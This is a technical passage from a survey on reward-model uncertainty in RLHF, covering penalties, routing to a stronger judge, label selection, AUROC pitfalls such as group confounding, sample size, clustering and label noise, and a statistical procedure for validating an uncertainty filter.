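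On summaries, AdvPO's lead over standard training drops from 57 points to 16 when both methods use reference responses, so most of the 57-point lead had little to do with uncertainty. The remaining leads of 10.5 and 16 points are each less than two standard errors from zero. The penalty on individual responses leads by 20 points on summaries, a little over two standard errors, but its lead on assistant replies could easily be due to chance.

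The researchers also chose the final policies differently. For standard training, they took the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. For AdvPO, they took one with a high reward and no continuous rise in uncertainty. This rule could have stopped AdvPO before it overoptimized, and applying it to standard training might have closed part of the gap between the two methods. That would still be a worthwhile use of uncertainty, but it only requires uncertainty to rise when a policy starts to overoptimize, not to predict error among individual responses.

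### A stronger penalty where rewards are uncertain

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, keep the rewards unchanged and vary the KL penalty. The penalty for moving the policy towards a response is larger if ten reward heads disagree about that response. They prove that a closely related method is less likely than its unweighted counterpart to make the policy worse when the reward errors are independent and Gaussian with known variances.

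They tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model that continued the openings of film reviews by up to ten tokens. For each method they trained 40 policies, four for each reward head, and adjusted the penalties so that both methods moved equally far from the starting policy. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters judged the results:

| Policy | Mean reward from the judge | Standard deviation across policies |
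|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Standard training | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Training with the variance-weighted penalty | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The weighted penalty reduced the spread, which Banerjee and Gopalan emphasize, but it also removed four-fifths of the improvement. The results do not clearly show the benefit the theorem predicts. If the policies' rewards are normally distributed, about 39% of those trained with the weighted penalty would score below the starting policy's mean, compared with 27% of those from standard training. On the same assumption, very bad outcomes were rarer with the weighted penalty, with about 2% of policies having a negative mean reward, compared with 8% for standard training.

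A much cruder method could also reduce the spread. A system that answered one prompt in five with a policy from standard training and the rest with the starting policy would have a mean reward of 0.22, the same as with the weighted penalty, and a standard deviation of only about 0.06. The smaller spread with the weighted penalty is therefore not evidence that the ten heads disagreed where the rewards were wrong.

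### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Routing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge tests the uncertainty more directly. Each pair sent to the judge raises expected accuracy by the difference between the judge's chance of ranking it correctly and the reward model's. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs is a natural comparison because both systems then use the same judge equally often.

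Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 human-labeled pairs. Its uncertainty measures how much a pair differs from the training data. They used DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, as the judge. They tested the system on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark in which the worse response often has the more attractive style.

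| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

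On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain quarter of the pairs gave about two-thirds of the improvement that sending it every pair would give. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the saving in time was smaller than the saving in calls, but routing by uncertainty was still more accurate than random routing for the same running time.

The study also reports rank correlations between uncertainty and accuracy, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench. These values are so small mostly because of the number of pairs, 2,985 and 11,943. The link is real but modest. If the calculations used individual pairs, the p-values correspond to correlations of about −0.2. Given the model's error rates, the error-detection AUROC would then be roughly 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench.

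Most of the lead that routing by uncertainty has over random routing could come from distinguishing safety questions from the rest. On RM-Bench, the judge was better than the reward model by 36 points in mathematics, 34 in code and 10 in chat, but by less than 1 point in safety. Suppose a router sent the judge no safety pairs and a random two-thirds of everything else. If safety pairs make up a third of the benchmark, this router would send 44% of all pairs and reach an average accuracy of about 81%, nearly the same as the 81.9% from routing by uncertainty.

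The chat pairs in RewardBench offer some evidence of a link between uncertainty and error within one type of pair. The reward model was right on 95.8% of them and the judge on 95.5%, but the combination reached 98.3% when the router sent the largest share of pairs to the judge. To beat both, the router must have sent pairs on which the judge did better and kept pairs on which the reward model did better. But there are only 358 chat pairs, so the improvement over the reward model is about nine pairs.

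Xu and colleagues did not compare their router with one that selects the pairs with the smallest margins. That comparison would show whether measuring distance from the training data works better than using confidence.

They also used routing during reinforcement learning. Policies trained with uncertainty-based routing won 28.9% to 29.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 26.5% to 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% for no routing. The differences all favor uncertainty, but each figure has a confidence interval of about two points either way and comes from one trained policy. Chance seems to affect these results considerably, since sending a random 6.4% of the pairs to the judge gave a worse policy than sending none, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model.

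### Choosing which pairs to label

Researchers can also use uncertainty to choose which pairs people label next. Dwaracherla and colleagues do this with an epistemic index, each value of which gives a different random reward function before training. Training fits all of these functions to the labels, but the loss penalizes moving away from the initial weights, which keeps the functions different where the labels provide little guidance. Disagreement therefore indicates where more labels could still change the predictions, though the average prediction there may already be right.

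*Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses the same kind of uncertainty to choose which responses people compare while the policy is still training. Fresh labels on a policy's own responses can be valuable however they are chosen, so comparing this method with a reward model trained once on old data would greatly exaggerate the value of uncertainty. The paper's online RLHF algorithm is a much better baseline because it trains similarly but lacks the components that estimate uncertainty.

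Even a weak link between uncertainty and error should affect which pairs a system selects. If both are normally distributed and their correlation is 0.36, the most uncertain of 16 random pairs will on average have an error about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean. Gleave and Irving's rules selected from batches of 16 and still did not significantly beat random selection. Either the link was weaker on human-labeled pairs, or labeling the pairs with larger errors did not improve the reward model much.

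### Why a real link may bring no gain

Pairs with large errors may make poor training examples because their labels are noisy or because they are so unusual that learning from them doesn't improve predictions on other pairs. A system that selects many pairs at once may also choose near-duplicates, because similar pairs tend to have similar uncertainty. Routing uncertain pairs to a judge can't correct the reward model's errors if the judge fails on the same pairs, however accurately the uncertainty identifies them.

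Penalties have a different weakness: uncertainty predicts the size of an error but not its direction. Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each reward equals the quality plus an independent error. The best estimate of the quality is then the reward divided by 1 plus the error variance:

| Reward | Error variance | Best estimate of quality | Reward minus half the variance |
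|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

The penalty ranks the more certain response higher in both pairs. This is correct for the two high rewards but wrong for the two low ones, where the uncertain response is probably less bad than its reward suggests. Best-of-n sampling uses only the highest rewards, so this error hardly matters there. Reinforcement learning also uses responses with low rewards, and a penalty could worsen what the model learns from them even if the variances were exactly right.

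Even perfectly accurate uncertainty estimates also help little if they hardly vary. Banerjee and Gopalan ran simulations in which they gave their method the exact variance of every reward. When the variances ranged from 3 to 100, the weighted constraint cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 without lowering the average. When they ranged only from 70 to 100, it cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.12.

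### Controls that separate the explanations

A few extra runs can distinguish a link with error from the other explanations:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The plain average of the same reward models | Whether averaging alone produces the gain |
| The same uncertainties, shuffled among responses to the same prompt | Whether it matters which response has which uncertainty |
| One constant uncertainty for every response | Whether the gain comes from a stronger penalty overall |
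| The average reward or the margin alone | Whether the uncertainty adds to what the rewards already show |

Shuffling keeps the size and spread of the penalties but breaks their connection with individual responses. In best-of-n sampling, this control is easy to beat because a shuffled penalty is noise. If the penalty's standard deviation is half that of the rewards, and both are normally distributed, the shuffled penalty reduces the gain in average reward by about 11%. A useful penalty must therefore also beat the plain average. In reinforcement learning, noise may prevent overoptimization, so the shuffled penalty could beat the plain average and is a more demanding control.

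The right constant control depends on the method. For Banerjee and Gopalan's method, it is an ordinary KL penalty with the same coefficient for every response. For a penalty subtracted from the reward, like the one Coste and colleagues used, a constant penalty is not a useful control. Subtracting the same amount from every reward has no effect on best-of-n sampling and almost none on reinforcement learning, which compares each reward with an expected value. The researcher should instead train the control policy on the ensemble's plain average reward and strengthen the KL penalty until both policies end up equally far from the starting policy. Both policies also need the same rule for choosing the final checkpoint.

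For routing and filtering, the margin control selects the same number of pairs, choosing those with the smallest margins. For a penalty, the equivalent control is a function of the average reward alone, such as one that flattens high rewards. One such function would reproduce the variance penalty exactly in the earlier example, where the reward models differ only in scale.

These controls may leave only a small difference, which takes many comparisons to detect. If one policy truly wins 52% of direct comparisons with another, an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% requires about 4,900 comparisons. Even that many would establish only that one trained policy is better than another. Separating the method's effect from random variation between training runs requires several runs of each method.

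## Mistakes of analysis that create or hide a correlation

An analysis of held-out pairs can produce a correlation between uncertainty and error even if the uncertainty doesn't help identify which rankings are wrong, and it can also hide a real correlation. Most of the published re-analyses that demonstrate this are about whether a language model's answer is correct, but the same statistics apply to a reward model's rankings.

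### Uncertainty and loss that share the margin

Log loss depends only on the margin and the label, so an uncertainty measure that also depends on the margin can correlate with it for that reason alone. Suppose the margin is 1 on half the pairs and 3 on the rest, and the labels are coin flips. The average log loss is 0.81 in the first group and 1.55 in the second, because the loss for a wrong ranking is 1.31 at a margin of 1 and 3.05 at a margin of 3. If the ensemble members differ only in scale, their margins also vary more in the second group, and the correlation between disagreement and log loss is 0.31. But half the rankings in each group are wrong, so the error-detection AUROC is 0.5. The correlation shows that the model is overconfident at large margins, but it doesn't help to find wrong rankings.

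When a reward model is calibrated, pairs with small margins have a higher expected loss, so any uncertainty measure that mostly reflects the margin will seem to predict loss. For an ideal reward model with uniformly distributed confidence, this effect alone can produce a correlation of 0.37.

To account for the coupling, a researcher can shuffle the disagreement values among pairs with nearly the same confidence, recompute the correlation, and repeat this a few hundred times. Shuffling keeps the part of the correlation that comes from confidence and removes the rest. If the original correlation is no higher than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that disagreement helps predict errors once confidence is known.

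The analysis can still create a correlation when the true probability p is known. If an ensemble's margin is wrong by a small amount δ, the KL divergence from p is about p(1 − p)δ²/2. If the members' margins have variance v, their probabilities have a variance of about [p(1 − p)]²v. Both quantities are largest near p = 0.5, so they can correlate even if v is unrelated to δ. With Gaussian errors of the same size everywhere, and true margins of 0 on half the pairs and 3 on the rest, the Spearman correlation between them is 0.42. With margins of 0 and 1, it is only 0.07.

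Gleave and Irving used these two quantities when they found a correlation of at most 0.36. Their reward models were right on only about 62% of human-labeled Reddit pairs, which suggests that most margins were small and that the coupling explains little of that correlation. Repeating the test with the variance of the margins and the squared error in the margin would show whether this is right.

### Differences between groups

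Suppose a test set has 100 mathematics pairs and 100 chat pairs. The reward model is more uncertain about every mathematics pair than about any chat pair, but within each category its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors:

| | Wrong rankings | Right rankings | Uncertainty | AUROC within the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 60 | Higher | 0.50 |
| Chat | 10 | 90 | Lower | 0.50 |

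The pooled AUROC compares each of the 50 wrong rankings with each of the 150 right ones, which makes 7,500 comparisons. In 3,600 of them, the wrong ranking is in mathematics and the right one is in chat, so the wrong one has the higher uncertainty. In another 600, the categories are reversed, so the right ranking has the higher uncertainty. The remaining 3,300 compare rankings in the same category, and the wrong one has the higher uncertainty in half of them. The pooled AUROC is therefore (3,600 + 1,650)/7,500 = 0.70.

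That figure is correct for a filter that will run on the same mixture. Discarding every mathematics pair would cut the error rate from 25% to 10%. But filtering by category label would work just as well, and the uncertainty would not help choose among several answers to one mathematics problem.

Pooling categories can also hide a correlation. If the AUROC were 0.70 within each category but every chat pair had higher uncertainty than any mathematics pair, the pooled AUROC would be (600 + 0.7 × 3,300)/7,500 = 0.39.

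Reversals like this occur in real data. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) re-analysed one language model's 11,019 answers to four sets of questions, with scores from 35 uncertainty methods. For 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUROC on all four sets, but the other had the higher pooled AUROC for some mixture of them. Replacing each method's scores with their ranks within each question set, using a mapping fitted on separate data, removed all 66 reversals.

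They also construct an extreme case in which a measure separates errors perfectly within each of four equally large groups, each with an error rate of 50%, but has a pooled AUROC of only 0.625 because its scores mostly reflect which group an item belongs to. A measure with an AUROC of 0.65 everywhere would score higher on the pooled data.

The groups may be as small as a single prompt. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined claims that a language model's internal activations predict within a few tokens whether it will solve a mathematics problem. In his reconstruction of one published result, the AUROC after four tokens was 0.849 when he pooled all the problems, but 0.496 when he compared only attempts at the same problem. The activations had evidently reflected how hard each problem was, which might have been predictable from the problem text alone. In a separate analysis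 of 192,000 answers, a measure of problem difficulty that used nothing from the answer reached an AUROC of 0.873.

Bulut points out that if a dataset has only one attempt per problem, every comparison is between different problems, so a high AUROC cannot show that the signal measures something about the attempt rather than the problem. A preference dataset with one pair per prompt has the same limitation, since its AUROC may be high only because the reward model is more uncertain about hard prompts.

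Length is another common source of group differences. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares uncertainty measures with the number of tokens in the answer. For one model and dataset, length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty measure had 0.69. For preference pairs, the equivalent baselines are the length of the longer response and the difference in length between the responses.

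Researchers can compute the AUROC within each category and length band, then report the average. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses an unweighted average across its test splits as its main result for this reason. Small groups make an unweighted average noisy, so it is often better to weight each group by the number of pairs it contains of one wrong and one right prediction.

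Reversing a score for some groups can make it look more predictive than it is within any group. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a score for detecting unsupported claims in answers from several language models. The pooled AUROC rose from 0.556 to 0.669 when the researchers reversed the score for the GPT and Mistral models, and the paper concludes that pooling had hidden a useful signal. But the AUROC was only 0.524 among the Llama models and 0.509 among the GPT and Mistral models, which is close to chance in either direction. Nearly all the improvement must have come from comparing answers across these two groups. The researchers also chose the reversal after seeing which way the score ran.

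### Too few errors

An AUROC depends on the number of wrong rankings as well as the total number of pairs. If uncertainty carries no information, its standard error is approximately

1 / √(12 × n × e(1 − e))

where n is the number of independent pairs and e is the error rate. To detect an AUROC of A with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the distance A − 0.5 must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The required number of pairs is therefore

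n = 2.80² / (12 × e(1 − e) × (A − 0.5)²)

With an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.55, this is 7.84/(12 × 0.1875 × 0.0025), or about 1,400 pairs. The table gives approximate numbers for other cases:

| Error rate | AUROC 0.55 | AUROC 0.60 | AUROC 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,900 | 730 | 320 |
| 25% | 1,400 | 350 | 150 |
| 40% | 1,100 | 270 | 120 |

With 200 pairs and an error rate of 25%, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.047, so an estimate of 0.50 would be compatible with true values from 0.41 to 0.59. The test would have an 18% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.55, and the smallest AUROC it would detect 80% of the time is 0.63. Since noisy labels can limit even an ideal reward model to an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7, a test of this size could easily miss a real link.

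When researchers publish mostly significant results, small test sets also make the link between uncertainty and errors look stronger than it is. With 200 pairs, an estimated AUROC has to be at least 0.59 to be significantly above chance. If the true AUROC is 0.55, the significant estimates will average about 0.62, more than twice as far from 0.5 as the true value.

Accurate reward models need especially large test sets because they make few errors. In the routing study by Xu and colleagues, the reward model ranked 95.8% of 358 chat pairs correctly, which leaves 15 errors. An AUROC calculated from those pairs would have a margin of error of about ±0.15.

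Comparing two uncertainty measures takes even more data. Suppose the AUROCs of ensemble disagreement and the margin differ by 0.02, and their estimates have a correlation of 0.8 because both use the same pairs. If the reward model gets 25% of pairs wrong, detecting the difference takes about 3,500 pairs. Testing each measure on a separate set would take about 17,000 pairs per set.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares methods for detecting false statements by language models. On a dataset with 30 questions, the top-ranked method depended on how the researchers calculated the AUROC. One method came first with 0.731 when they averaged the AUROCs from separate folds of the data, but when they pooled the folds it scored 0.688 and another method came first with 0.728. The paper warns against reading much into close rankings.

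The standard error formula is also unreliable for very small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the normal distribution for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For a small set of independent pairs, a permutation test is safer. The researcher shuffles which rankings count as wrong, recomputes the AUROC each time, and checks how often it is at least as far from 0.5 as the original.

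### Pairs that share a prompt or a response

These sample sizes assume independent pairs. If annotators rank four responses to one prompt, they produce six pairs, and each response appears in three. A reward model that badly overrates one response may therefore make three errors for the same reason. A set of 1,400 such pairs comes from only about 233 prompts.

A rough correction is to multiply the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their contributions to the statistic. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1.9 times as large, so 1,400 pairs carry about as much information as 740 independent ones.

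The correction can be much bigger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recalculated the standard errors of language model scores to account for related questions. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages.

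Miller's formulas are for averages such as accuracy. For an AUROC, bootstrapping by prompt is easier. The researcher randomly draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each one, and recomputes the AUROC. The middle 95% of the AUROCs from a few thousand repetitions gives a confidence interval. To compare two uncertainty measures, the researcher computes both AUROCs on each resample and takes the difference. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that compares language models and accounts for both pairing and clusters.

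*RewardUQ* adds flipped copies of pairs to measure calibration. Counting a pair and its copy as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4.

Bootstrapping prompts estimates how much the result might change with other test data, but not how much it might change if the researcher retrained the reward model. Suppose five training runs give AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error across runs is then 0.0045, but if all five runs are tested on the same 200 pairs, the standard error from the choice of pairs may still be near 0.047. An error bar based only on the runs would be about ten times too short for a claim about new pairs.

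Gleave and Irving bootstrapped their five training runs to get the confidence intervals for their label selection experiment. With 50,719 test pairs, the sampling error in accuracy would be only about 0.2 percentage points if the pairs were independent, so they were right to focus on variation between runs. With a smaller test set, the intervals would also have needed to include the sampling error from the test pairs. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a conference checklist with an item for stating which sources of variation the error bars cover. Stating them would prevent most confusion about what the intervals measure.

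Bootstrap samples also add no new data. Traub and colleagues drew 500 from each test set, averaged the results over training runs, and tested the 500 differences between each pair of confidence scores for significance. That test treats every resample as an independent observation, so drawing more resamples can make almost any difference significant. Even if two scores were equally good, it would declare one significantly better about nine times in ten. Their results still show that the choice between AURC and AUGRC changes the rankings on these test sets, but the significance tests don't show that either ranking would hold on new data. The share of resamples in which the difference changes sign would be a better guide to that.

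### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

A researcher can define ensemble disagreement as the variance of the rewards, the margins or the probabilities, or as the share of members in the majority. The number of members, the network layer and the random seed can also vary. If the researcher tries all these options on the evaluation set and reports only the best, the reported correlation will be too high.

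Suppose a researcher tests 20 uninformative measures, with independent results, on 200 pairs, and the reward model gets 25% of them wrong. The best measure will have an AUROC of about 0.59 on average, or 0.60 if the researcher can also reverse measures that come out below 0.5. The chance that at least one of the 20 is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Real measures usually overlap, which makes the inflation smaller.

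Thresholds and tuning parameters cause the same problem. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), for example, chose a parameter of its uncertainty measure from nine values by maximising AUROC on three benchmarks. If the final comparison uses the same items, this choice favours the tuned measure over competitors with fixed settings. Using other items for the comparison avoids the problem.

The simplest remedy is to make every analysis choice on one set of prompts and test the result once on another. Movahhedrad and colleagues fixed the 595 comparisons, the labels and the direction of every score before computing any results. They then split the data into 5,605 answers for discovery and 5,414 for confirmation, keeping all questions about the same story in the same set.

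Bulut went further and set a criterion for success in advance. He would count signals from early in a language model's reasoning as informative only if they significantly raised the AUROC when added to a baseline that used just the question, the difficulty rating and the model's identity. On the test problems, which he used once, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.05 to 0.17. Without the baseline, 0.85 would have looked like a success. The wide interval still allows for a moderate benefit.

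If no separate data are available, the researcher should report every measure tried and correct for how many there were. With 20 measures, under the simplest correction, the best measure is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

*PARALLAX* (2026) applies three checks to classifiers reported to detect false statements from a language model's activations with an AUROC above 0.85: a bootstrap interval, a test with shuffled labels, and a comparison with a classifier that sees only the text. Shuffled test labels will give an AUROC near 0.5 even if the classifier relies entirely on the style of the text, so the comparison with the text-only classifier is the more important check. From that comparison, the researchers judged that some of the high AUROCs were artifacts of how the benchmarks were built. A similar test could compare a reward model's uncertainty with a small classifier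 that predicts ranking errors from the category and the lengths of the responses.

### Reward models with different accuracy

Risk-coverage areas reward accuracy as well as good uncertainty. The table compares a model whose uncertainty is useless with a less accurate one whose error rate rises steadily with its uncertainty:

| | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
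| Model 2 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Lower areas are better, so model 1 scores better on both even though only model 2 has informative uncertainty. That ranking is reasonable for choosing a complete system, but not for learning whether uncertainty predicts errors. Subtracting the best possible area, which gives the excess AURC, doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Two models with these error rates and useless uncertainty would have excess AURCs of 0.18 and 0.25.

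An ensemble can have a better risk-coverage curve than a single reward model just because averaging reduces errors, even if its members' disagreement doesn't help predict those errors. To avoid this, a researcher can keep the ensemble's average ranking fixed, so that the errors are the same, and draw two curves, one ordering the preference pairs by the ensemble's confidence and the other by its disagreement.

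Comparisons between benchmarks need the same caution. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that existing reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. A difference that large would substantially change the area under the risk-coverage curve even if uncertainty ranked errors equally well on both benchmarks.

### Faulty labels, ties and familiar test items

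The effect of annotators' accidental mistakes on AUROC depends on whether those mistakes are related to the uncertainty. Suppose a reward model is really wrong on 20% of pairs, its uncertainty predicts those errors with an AUROC of 0.70, and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. The measured AUROC falls to 0.63. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such random mistakes pull every uncertainty method's AUROC towards 0.5 but don't change the methods' expected order, as long as the labels are better than chance.

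Labelling mistakes that correlate with uncertainty are worse, because they can favor one method over another. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four language models and four sets of questions, using seven automatic ways to decide whether an answer was correct. Some of these compare the words in the answer with those in a reference answer, and they tended to mark long answers wrong even when people judged them correct. Several uncertainty methods also give longer answers higher uncertainty, so they appeared to detect errors when the labels were wrong. Under these labels, answer length alone predicted errors about as well as real uncertainty methods, but it came last when a language model judged correctness. The language model's judgments also agreed better with people's in a check of 450 answers.

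Errors in preference labels could produce the same false correlation. For example, a reward model might always rank the better response higher, while hurried annotators choose the wrong response in 30% of pairs with a large difference in length and 10% of the other pairs. If each type makes up half the data and the model is more uncertain about every pair with a large difference in length, its uncertainty predicts disagreement with the labels with an AUROC of 0.66, although the model has made no real errors.

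The annotators' habit can also hide a correlation. If the reward model has learned it, the original labels will count the resulting mistakes as right, so uncertainty that identifies those mistakes will look uninformative. Relabeling a random sample of pairs more carefully can reveal both problems. The sample should include rankings that the original labels count as right, because checking only the apparent errors would miss the hidden ones. If a language model does the relabeling, it should be unrelated to the reward model, and people should check some of its decisions.

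Ties can create a correlation between uncertainty and error by definition. When a reward model gives two responses exactly the same reward, the pair has the highest possible uncertainty and also counts as a ranking error. Suppose this happens on 5% of pairs, and the model is wrong on 20% of the rest, with no relation to its uncertainty. The AUROC is then 0.60, but it would be 0.50 without the ties. Researchers should report the number of exact ties and repeat the analysis without them. They should also say how they handled pairs on which annotators had no preference. Forcing a choice adds labels that are close to random, while removing the pairs makes the test easier.

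Test items that were also in the training data form another hidden group. Suppose half the test pairs were in a reward model's training data, and the model is wrong on 5% of those but 25% of the others. If it is more uncertain about every new pair than about any training pair, the AUROC is 0.70 even if its uncertainty is useless among the new pairs. After deployment every pair is new, and the AUROC drops to 0.50.

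Overlap between training and test data is a concern for reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found that 5,402 prompts in its training set of about 80,000 pairs overlapped with RewardBench. A cleaned version still had 445 overlapping prompts. Reward models retrained on the cleaned data scored higher on RewardBench, so the overlap had not inflated their accuracy. It could still have affected the link between uncertainty and error. Checking this would require computing the AUROC separately for overlapping and new prompts.

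*RewardBench* (2024) warns of possible contamination and says that most of its labels come from semi-automatic methods followed by manual checks, not from human preferences. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people, so it is better for testing uncertainty, at least until its prompts also end up in training sets.

### What a paper should report

- The exact definitions of uncertainty and error, including whether the variance is of rewards, margins or probabilities
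- The number of prompts, pairs and ranking errors, and the treatment of ties
- The reward model's accuracy, the AUROC of its uncertainty, and the AUROC of its confidence on the same rankings
- Results within each category and length band, with category and length alone as baselines
- A confidence interval from resampling prompts, and the variation between training runs as a separate figure
- Every uncertainty measure, threshold and seed tried, and the data used to choose among them
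- The source of the labels, and how often a careful relabeling of a random sample agrees with them
- Any known overlap between the test prompts and the training data, including the data behind the starting model

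## How to validate an uncertainty filter before use

To find out how many errors a particular filter will let through, a developer has to decide what the filter is for, choose a threshold, and count the errors on new labeled pairs from the policy the filter will be used with. An AUROC above 0.5 is not enough to determine this number.

### Set a limit that the labels allow

Before collecting any data, the developer should write down what the filter will decide (for example, which pairs to drop from training), the highest error rate they will accept among the pairs it keeps, and the smallest share of pairs it must keep to be useful. A filter that keeps only 5% of pairs may be useless even if the error rate among those pairs is very low.

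Label noise restricts which error-rate limits a filter can meet. Even with the ideal reward model from the earlier example, whose confidence is uniform between 0.5 and 1, a filter would have to discard 60% of pairs to get the error rate down to 10%. If the model's confidence were uniform between 0.5 and 0.8, no filter could get the rate below 20%.

A filter can meet a stricter limit if each label is the majority choice of several annotators. If 80% of people would choose the better response, a single annotator's label contradicts a correct ranking 20% of the time, but the majority of five contradicts it only 6% of the time. The limit then refers to disagreement with majorities, so the developer should use the same kind of label in every later test.

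### Label the policy's own responses

The test pairs should consist of responses to the prompts expected in use, generated by the policy that the developer will train or whose responses the reward model will rank. Held-out pairs from the reward model's training dataset are a poor substitute. Xu and colleagues found that their reward model's average uncertainty was higher on two outside benchmarks than on the dataset it was trained on. A threshold that discards a tenth of the pairs from the training dataset could therefore discard far more from other sources, and the error rate among the pairs it keeps could also change.

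For best-of-n sampling, annotators should compare the winning response to each prompt with other responses to the same prompt. Random pairs aren't enough, because the user sees only the winner, which the reward model is especially likely to have overrated.

The developer then splits the labeled pairs by prompt into two parts, one for choosing the threshold and one for testing it. Keeping only one pair per prompt avoids the clustering problem described in the previous section.

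### Test the threshold on separate pairs

Suppose the limit is 10%, and the filter keeps 1,000 test pairs, of which the reward model ranks 80 wrongly. The observed error rate is 8%, but the true rate could be higher. The normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

0.08 + 1.645 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) = 0.094

The exact binomial bound is the error rate b at which the chance of seeing 80 or fewer errors in 1,000 pairs is 5%. It solves

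sum over j from 0 to 80 of C(1,000, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(1,000 − j) = 0.05

where C(1,000, j) is the number of ways to choose which j pairs are wrong. The solution is 9.6%, so the filter passes. With 24 errors among 300 pairs, the observed rate is the same but the filter fails:

| Kept pairs | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound, normal approximation | Upper bound, exact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
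| 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 9.4% | 9.6% | Pass |
| 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.6% | 11.1% | Fail |

The exact bound is safer for small samples. With 22 errors among 300 pairs, for example, the normal approximation gives 9.8% and the exact bound is 10.3%.

A filter can fail the test even if its true error rate is below the limit. A filter with a true error rate of 8% would pass about 70% of the time with 1,000 kept pairs and only 30% of the time with 300. It would need about 1,350 kept pairs to have an 80% chance of passing, while a filter with a true rate of 5% would need about 200. With 1,000 kept pairs, a filter with a true rate of 7% would pass 96% of the time. It therefore makes sense to aim well below the limit when choosing the threshold on the first part of the data.

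### Compare it with simpler filters

A filter can pass this test even if its uncertainty measure is worthless, because the reward model may already be accurate enough without it. The developer should therefore also discard the same number of test pairs at random, and then the same number with the smallest margins. Suppose the 1,000 kept pairs came from a test set of 1,250:

| Filter | Errors among 1,000 kept pairs | Errors among 250 discarded pairs |
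|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty discarded | 80 | 58 |
| Smallest margin discarded | 84 | 54 |
| Random pairs discarded (average) | 110 | 28 |

The uncertainty filter clearly beats random discarding, although 192 of the 250 rankings it discards are correct. It is much less clear that the filter beats the margin.

Most of the pairs in the first two rows are the same, so the comparison should use only the pairs on which the filters differ. Suppose both filters keep the same 850 pairs, and each keeps another 150 that the other discards. Those 150 pairs include 14 errors for the uncertainty filter and 18 for the margin filter. The difference of four errors has a standard error of about √(14 + 18) = 5.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Both filters meet the 10% limit, and if the uncertainty comes from an ensemble, the margin of a single model might work as well with a fraction of the computation.

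### Look at what the filter discards

The bound applies to the average error rate across all kept pairs, so the rate in one category can be much higher. If 750 of 1,000 kept pairs are chat with a 4% error rate and 250 are mathematics with a 20% error rate, the total is still 80 errors. A developer who cares about mathematics needs a separate limit for it and enough mathematics pairs to test that limit.

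The developer should also compare the topic, length and difficulty of kept and discarded pairs, and read a random sample of both. If the filter removes most of the hard prompts or long answers, a policy trained on the rest will learn little about them, even if the kept rankings are accurate. For tasks with checkable answers, the policy's success rate is a reasonable measure of difficulty.

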